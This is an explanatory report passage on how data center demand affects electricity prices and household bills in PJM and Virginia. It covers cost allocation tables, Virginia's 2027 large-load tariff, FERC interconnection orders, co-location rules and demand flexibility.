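New gas projects have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from applying to connect to PJM's grid to signing a connection agreement. In July 2025, PJM (2025) said that companies had yet to build more than 46,000 MW of projects it had already approved, many of which faced permit, equipment or financial problems.

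The capacity price is also too low to support a new plant but higher than many existing plants need. PJM estimates that a new gas turbine would need about $663 per megawatt-day in its first year, twice the cap. An auction also guarantees the price for only one year. Existing turbines needed about $130 to cover the costs they could avoid by closing, but received $270 in 2025/26, so much of the extra money went to plants that would probably have stayed open anyway.

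### Does the 57% include capacity payments?

The 57% study's price measure doesn't include PJM's capacity payments, but it probably includes some of the costs they cover, because the team's basic model has no separate capacity price. The $88,000 a year per megawatt for the gas turbine in the earlier example equals $241 per megawatt-day.

The model is unlikely to reproduce PJM's recent prices. In the model, enough plants can be built for data centers by 2030, while PJM is thousands of megawatts short and therefore pays existing plants more. The model also has no price cap like PJM's and no rules that reduce the credit for gas plants after a storm.

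The 57% figure comes from comparing two scenarios for 2030, but PJM's customers have been paying the higher capacity price since June 2025. Some of the increase that the study projects for Virginia may therefore already be in today's bills as higher capacity charges.

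## Who pays for the new plants and lines, and can households be protected?

Utilities usually spread the cost of new power plants and high-voltage lines across all their customers, so households can end up helping to pay for those built for data centers. Regulators can make data centers cover more of that cost by requiring long contracts and minimum payments, as Virginia will from January 2027. Even with such contracts, data centers can still raise the market price of electricity unless new supply is added or demand falls at busy times.

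### How regulators divide the costs

A utility adds up what it spends on generation, transmission and distribution, then divides each total among classes of similar customers. State regulators review the division, and each class is supposed to pay roughly what it costs to serve. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditor, gives the shares that Dominion uses:

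| Customer class | Generation costs | Transmission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 41% | 55% |
| Small and medium businesses | 19% | 17% |
| Large businesses | 15% | 11% |
| Largest customers, including most data centers | 26% | 16% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

When some customers' demand grows faster than others', the rest pay a smaller share of the costs, but they can still pay more in total. Suppose a utility divides $1 billion a year of transmission costs according to peak demand, which is 6 GW for households, 3 GW for businesses and 1 GW for data centers. Households pay $600 million. Data centers then grow to 3 GW, and the utility spends another $400 million a year on lines to serve them. Households now account for half of the 12 GW peak, so they pay half of $1.4 billion, or $700 million.

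The same formula applies to every class, but households pay $100 million more for lines they didn't need. If the new lines cost less than $200 million a year, households would pay less than before, because data centers would also take over part of the cost of the old lines.

Regulators can also fall behind as data center growth changes households' share of costs. Virginia's State Corporation Commission reviews Dominion's rates every one or two years. JLARC gives the example of a utility that charges households 55% of its costs after data center growth has reduced their proper share to 52%. On $1 billion of costs, they would overpay by $30 million a year. If a forecast set their share too low, they would underpay.

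Local distribution costs are less of a problem. A large data center usually connects to the transmission system through its own substation, and Dominion's contracts require minimum payments that cover the substation's full cost. Virginia's electric cooperatives make data centers pay for substations as they are built. JLARC found one gap in these protections. When a utility raises the voltage of a transmission line to serve data centers, it may also have to upgrade other customers' substations along the line.

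### When a data center never opens

Utilities recover the cost of plants and transmission lines over 20 to 40 years. If the utility in the example builds the lines and the new data centers don't come, households still account for 60% of peak demand, so their annual payments rise by $240 million, to $840 million, to cover lines that nobody needs. Households face a similar cost if a data center closes early or uses much less power than planned.

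Data centers can also leave their utility. Virginia lets customers that use more than 90 MW buy power from another supplier, and the utility then divides the fixed costs of its plants among its remaining customers. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer left, the others would pay over $600 million more a year, or about $150 for a typical household. Few data centers have left so far. Those that do must normally give five years' notice before coming back, so the utility has time to find power for them.

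Cooperatives face a more immediate risk because they are small and buy most of the power for their data centers on PJM's market. One cooperative told JLARC that power for 4,000 MW of expected data centers could cost $20 million to $40 million a week, and more than $100 million in a week if prices rose to the levels of the 2022 winter storm. If a data center didn't pay, the cooperative's other members would owe the money, so some cooperatives require deposits and weekly payments.

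### Have data centers already shifted costs to households?

JLARC found no significant cost shift in Virginia as of 2024. Its consultant, E3, calculated how Dominion and two cooperatives should divide their costs among customers, and the rates they charged closely matched the results. The largest differences were in Dominion's transmission costs. Households paid 55% of these instead of the 53% E3 calculated, and the customer class that includes most data centers paid 16% instead of 18%. Those differences slightly favor data centers, but JLARC considered them small.

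Harvard Law School researchers Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe are much more suspicious. They examined nearly 50 regulatory cases nationwide, according to Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*. Many contracts between utilities and technology companies are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a data center pays its full cost. Martin and Peskoe also cite a lawsuit alleging that Duke Energy hid a $325 million discount for one large customer and planned to recover the money from other customers.

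This is good evidence that utilities have the opportunity and sometimes the motive to shift costs, but it doesn't measure how much cost they have shifted. The Duke case is an allegation about one customer. The Data Center Coalition replied that state commissions have the expertise to set fair rates, and a Georgia Power executive testified that 3,300 MW of new generation for data centers would lower other customers' bills.

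A data center's contract may end before customers finish paying for the plants built to serve it. Entergy Louisiana proposed 2,250 MW of gas plants for a Meta data center and says Meta has guaranteed their cost for 15 years. If customers pay for the plants over 30 years, the guarantee covers only the first half. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that has seen the confidential agreements, is looking into what happens after the guarantee ends.

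The Union of Concerned Scientists cites about $4 billion in costs for connecting data centers to the grid. Where utilities recover such costs through ordinary transmission rates, households pay much of the total, spread over several decades, and data centers pay a share.

These findings can all be true. JLARC tested ordinary rates at three Virginia utilities, while the Harvard researchers were mainly concerned with special contracts, most of them elsewhere. And JLARC itself expected households to pay more later. It estimated how much data center growth would add to the generation and transmission charges of a Dominion household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, in 2024 dollars:

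| Data center growth | Added per month by 2030 | Added per month by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as demand would allow | $22 to $23 | $33 to $37 |
| Half as much added demand | $6 to $7 | $14 |

JLARC called the first scenario very difficult to achieve because companies would have to build plants and lines faster than they ever have. Even the second scenario would require 80% to 90% more generating capacity by 2040.

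### What Virginia's new rate class requires

In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a large-load tariff for Dominion, a separate set of prices and contract terms for customers that use more than 25 MW. American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class* gives the main terms. From January 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their contracted generation demand, even if they use less. Contracts last 14 years, and customers owe the minimum even if they never build the data center.

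Leaving out fuel, the monthly charge works like this:

$$\text{charge} = w \times \max(u,\ 0.85c) + g \times \max(u,\ 0.60c)$$

In this formula, *c* is the contracted demand, *u* is the demand the data center actually reaches, *w* is the price per kilowatt for transmission and distribution, and *g* is the price per kilowatt for generation. Each "max" is the larger of the two numbers in its brackets.

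A data center that contracts for 100 MW but uses only 50 MW would still pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. If transmission and distribution (*w*) cost $8 per kilowatt and generation (*g*) cost $12, it would pay $680,000 for transmission and distribution and $720,000 for generation.

| Demand reached | Monthly charge | Charge without minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
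| 70 MW | $1.52 million | $1.40 million |
| 50 MW | $1.40 million | $1.00 million |
| 0 MW | $1.40 million | $0 |

If the data center uses half of its 100 MW, it pays 70% of the full charge instead of 50%. Other customers may have to pay the remaining $600,000 a month if Dominion built for the full 100 MW and can't find another use for the capacity. The minimum matters most when a data center never opens, because it raises the payment from nothing to $1.4 million a month.

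The 14-year term limits the protection. If customers pay for a plant in equal amounts over 30 years, a 60% minimum for 14 years guarantees only 28% of the total. On the same assumption, the 85% minimum for lines guarantees about 40%. As long as Virginia's demand is growing quickly, a new customer would probably take over capacity that one data center abandons. The danger is a slowdown across the industry. JLARC warned that a few companies own much of the industry, so a single company's failed AI product could reduce demand substantially.

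Minimum payments also wouldn't help in the earlier example, where the data centers open as planned and households still pay $100 million more. To prevent that, regulators would have to assign the cost of the new lines directly to data centers or give them a larger share of all fixed costs. JLARC made the same point in 2024 when it said that a separate class is only a first step. In the same 2025 decision, the commission let Dominion raise a typical household's bill by $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027.

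Other states have taken similar steps. Ohio and Oregon approved minimum payments in 2025. Kentucky has long restricted special contracts. A utility there may offer a discount only when it has spare generation and for no more than five years, and the price must still exceed the cost of the power.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Virginia Business' *More data centers equal more electricity demand* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The companies promised to pay for the grid improvements and new power plants that their larger data centers need.

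The promise goes further than Virginia's tariff, which guarantees only part of those costs. But a utility can't plan around it until a contract or an approved rate specifies how much a company owes, for how long, and what happens if it cancels. A company and its utility can also easily disagree about which improvements a data center "needs," for example when a line that serves a new data center also replaces a 50-year-old one. The pledge doesn't cover data centers whose owners didn't sign it.

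### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, while states regulate the rates that homes and businesses pay. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider making large customers pay for all the grid upgrades they cause. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with orders to the six grid operators it regulates, which include PJM but not ERCOT. The operators must revise their interconnection rules or show that the existing rules are fair. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes the changes.

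The orders apply to sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. Whoever buys transmission service for such a site would have to sign an agreement to pay the owner of the lines a minimum amount, backed by collateral. This is meant to keep other customers from paying for upgrades before a data center starts using power, or when it doesn't open, which FERC calls the "no-show" problem. Applicants would also have to disclose similar requests elsewhere, which should reduce the double counting that inflates demand forecasts.

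The local utility often buys the transmission service, and FERC doesn't control how the utility charges its own customers. If a utility owes $10 million under one of these agreements, state regulators decide whether the data center or all the utility's customers pay it. FERC acknowledged that states are responsible for preventing data centers' costs from being shifted to other customers.

The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM wants to study new data centers and power plants together in a one-year review. FERC said in June that studying a large customer's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days, so the length of PJM's review may be disputed.

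### PJM's attempts

PJM has tried to keep data centers from worsening its capacity shortage, with limited success. Its most ambitious plan, the *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (August 2026), would have let new large customers connect without bringing their own supply, provided they cut their use before other customers did in an emergency. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for the new customers from the 2029/30 auction onward.

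That second part could have lowered bills. In the earlier auction example, a 1.5% increase in the requirement raised the capacity price from $250 to $400 per megawatt-day. If new data centers caused the whole increase, leaving them out would bring the price back to $250 for everyone.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. It found that the rules for cutting off data centers intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). In March, FERC had also rejected a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted large customers to wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. PJM had objected that the complaint would limit its options for dealing with large customers, RTO Insider reported.

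PJM postponed the separate auction it had proposed in August to fill its shortfall. It had planned to take offers from September 30, but postponed after FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay (Howland (2026), *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Department of Energy then urged PJM to track which projects open, shrink or disappear, so that it could charge the customers whose demand requires new plants (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

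By November, analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW in the auction, down from 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of data center demand. If PJM had signed long contracts for the full amount in September, someone would have had to pay for plants that are no longer needed under the new forecasts.

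In June, FERC accepted a faster process for connecting large new plants to PJM's grid, open to up to ten requests a year (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026).

### Texas

Texas regulators adopted their own connection rules for data centers in September 2026, after weakening the version they proposed in March. They dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start using power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The fee would have discouraged developers from requesting power in several places at once, so dropping it probably leaves more speculative projects in the state's forecasts. How Texas divides transmission costs among customers depends on the separate review of its four-peak method.

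### Why tariffs can't stop the market price from rising

A tariff can assign a data center the cost of a particular line or plant, but it can't assign an increase in the wholesale price the same way, because every buyer pays that price, including utilities with no data centers. JLARC concluded that even with new customer classes, it might be impossible to shield anyone from higher energy prices. It added that slowing data center growth in Virginia might not help much, since companies could build in other PJM states and raise prices across the region.

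A tariff does not remove the rise in wholesale prices that the 57% study projects. How much of that rise reaches Dominion's households depends on how much power the utility buys. Virginia Business reports that Dominion generates about 85% of its customers' power and buys the rest from PJM. The earlier Virginia estimate assumed that customers pay the full increase on the power Dominion buys and 13% of it on the power it generates. If Dominion buys 15% of its power, about 26% of the increase would reach customers, so a 57% rise in the wholesale price would add about $7 a month to a 900 kWh bill. That is well below the $12 to $19 for a utility that buys 40% to 70% of its power, but it leaves out the cost of new plants and lines, which JLARC's estimates include.

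A bill in Virginia's 2026 legislative session would have shifted some of this cost to large customers by letting Dominion charge them for the power it buys from PJM when demand spikes. Households would have saved about $5.50 a month, or 4%, while large customers' costs would have risen by about 16%. In early March the two houses were still negotiating over the bill. Such a law can change how one utility's market costs are split among its customers, but it doesn't change the market price, so customers in Maryland or Ohio would gain nothing.

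### Can data centers bring their own power?

A data center that adds as much supply as it uses can leave the market price roughly unchanged, but only if the supply is new. In the three-plant region from the beginning, each plant can produce 1,000 MWh an hour, at $20, $30 and $60 per MWh, and other customers use 1,800 MWh. If a data center that needs 400 MWh builds a plant to match, the price stays at $30. If it signs a contract for 400 MWh from the existing $30 plant and takes that power off the grid, the two cheaper plants have only 1,600 MWh left for everyone else, so the $60 plant has to start and the price doubles to $60.

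FERC's rules partly address this. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing PJM plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a data center next door until the transmission upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner pays for them. That protects reliability, but it doesn't replace the cheap power that other customers lose.

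On-site plants can shift costs too. Suppose a 500 MW data center has a 450 MW plant of its own and pays transmission charges only on the 50 MW it normally takes from the grid. When its plant breaks down, it needs all 500 MW, so the grid must have that much ready, and other customers pay for most of it. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) found that PJM's rules allowed this kind of cost shifting. The commission told PJM to limit it and to offer a choice of services for data centers located beside power plants:

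- With full network service, the grid plans for the data center's entire demand.
- With firm contract demand, the data center can always draw up to an agreed limit and pays for that amount.
- With non-firm contract demand, PJM can interrupt the supply. It doesn't need to plan capacity for this customer, so the customer pays no capacity charge.

The rules forbid data centers from saving money by taking interruptible service when capacity is expensive and switching to firm service when it is cheap, as Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) explains. FERC accepted part of PJM's version of the rules in April 2026 and sent the rest back for changes.

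New power supply beside data centers can help households, but it takes a long time to build. In Zhou and colleagues' Texas model, local gas plants cut the increase in household costs by almost half. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie argues that customers are fully protected only when the equipment built for data centers stays off utilities' books, for example because the data centers buy power from other companies (Government Technology's *Who Exactly Will Pay for More AI-Supporting Data Centers?*). The Harvard researchers suggest putting power plants and data centers on shared sites with no grid connection, though these sites would still compete with utilities for gas and turbines.

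### Can data centers use less at busy times?

Cutting demand for a few hours can lower the price for everyone without waiting for a new plant. In the three-plant region, the data center raises demand from 1,800 to 2,200 MWh, so the $60 plant sets the price. If the data center postpones 250 MWh of computing until an hour when demand is lower, demand falls to 1,950 MWh. The two cheaper plants can meet that, and the price drops back to $30.

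Most of the saving goes to other customers, who save $54,000 in that hour, while the data center saves $12,000 if it also pays $30 for the power it uses later. The company won't postpone the work if doing so costs it $20,000, even though everyone together would come out far ahead. Grid operators therefore have a reason to pay data centers to cut their use, or to make such cuts a condition of connecting.

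Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, estimated the effect with a capacity expansion model of Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western grid. Data centers in the model could shift up to a fifth of their demand by 1 to 24 hours. The researchers based this limit on typical operations, in which a data center runs at 80% of its capacity and has room to catch up on postponed work.

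The total cost of building and running the power system fell in every case, by up to 5% in Texas. That saving is smaller than the wholesale price increases in most of the forecasts above, though the two aren't directly comparable, because a small change in total cost can accompany a large change in peak prices. The model also moves computing to the hours that are best for the whole grid, but real companies would need a reason to do that. Knittel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that modest flexibility could make room for most of the expected growth in data centers without new plants. Even then, existing plants would run more in the hours when data centers aren't cutting back, which can raise prices.

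Flexibility cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 40% in Texas, where wind and solar power are plentiful, but raised them by up to 3% in the other two regions, because steadier demand suits coal plants. With full flexibility, the average Mid-Atlantic coal plant ran at 59% of its capacity instead of 50%.

Data center companies object mainly to leaving expensive equipment idle. They told JLARC that they want to use it as fully as possible and would put any energy they saved toward more computing. One representative said, "a 200 MW data center is going to be a 200 MW data center." Some work also can't wait, such as processing bank payments or answering chatbot users, though companies can more easily pause the training of an AI model.

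PJM's rejected plan offered a way around this by letting data centers switch to their backup generators while they cut their grid use. Nearly all of Virginia's data centers have diesel generators, but most are allowed to run them only in emergencies and for maintenance because of the pollution. The generators could therefore help prevent a blackout, but not lower prices on an ordinary hot afternoon.
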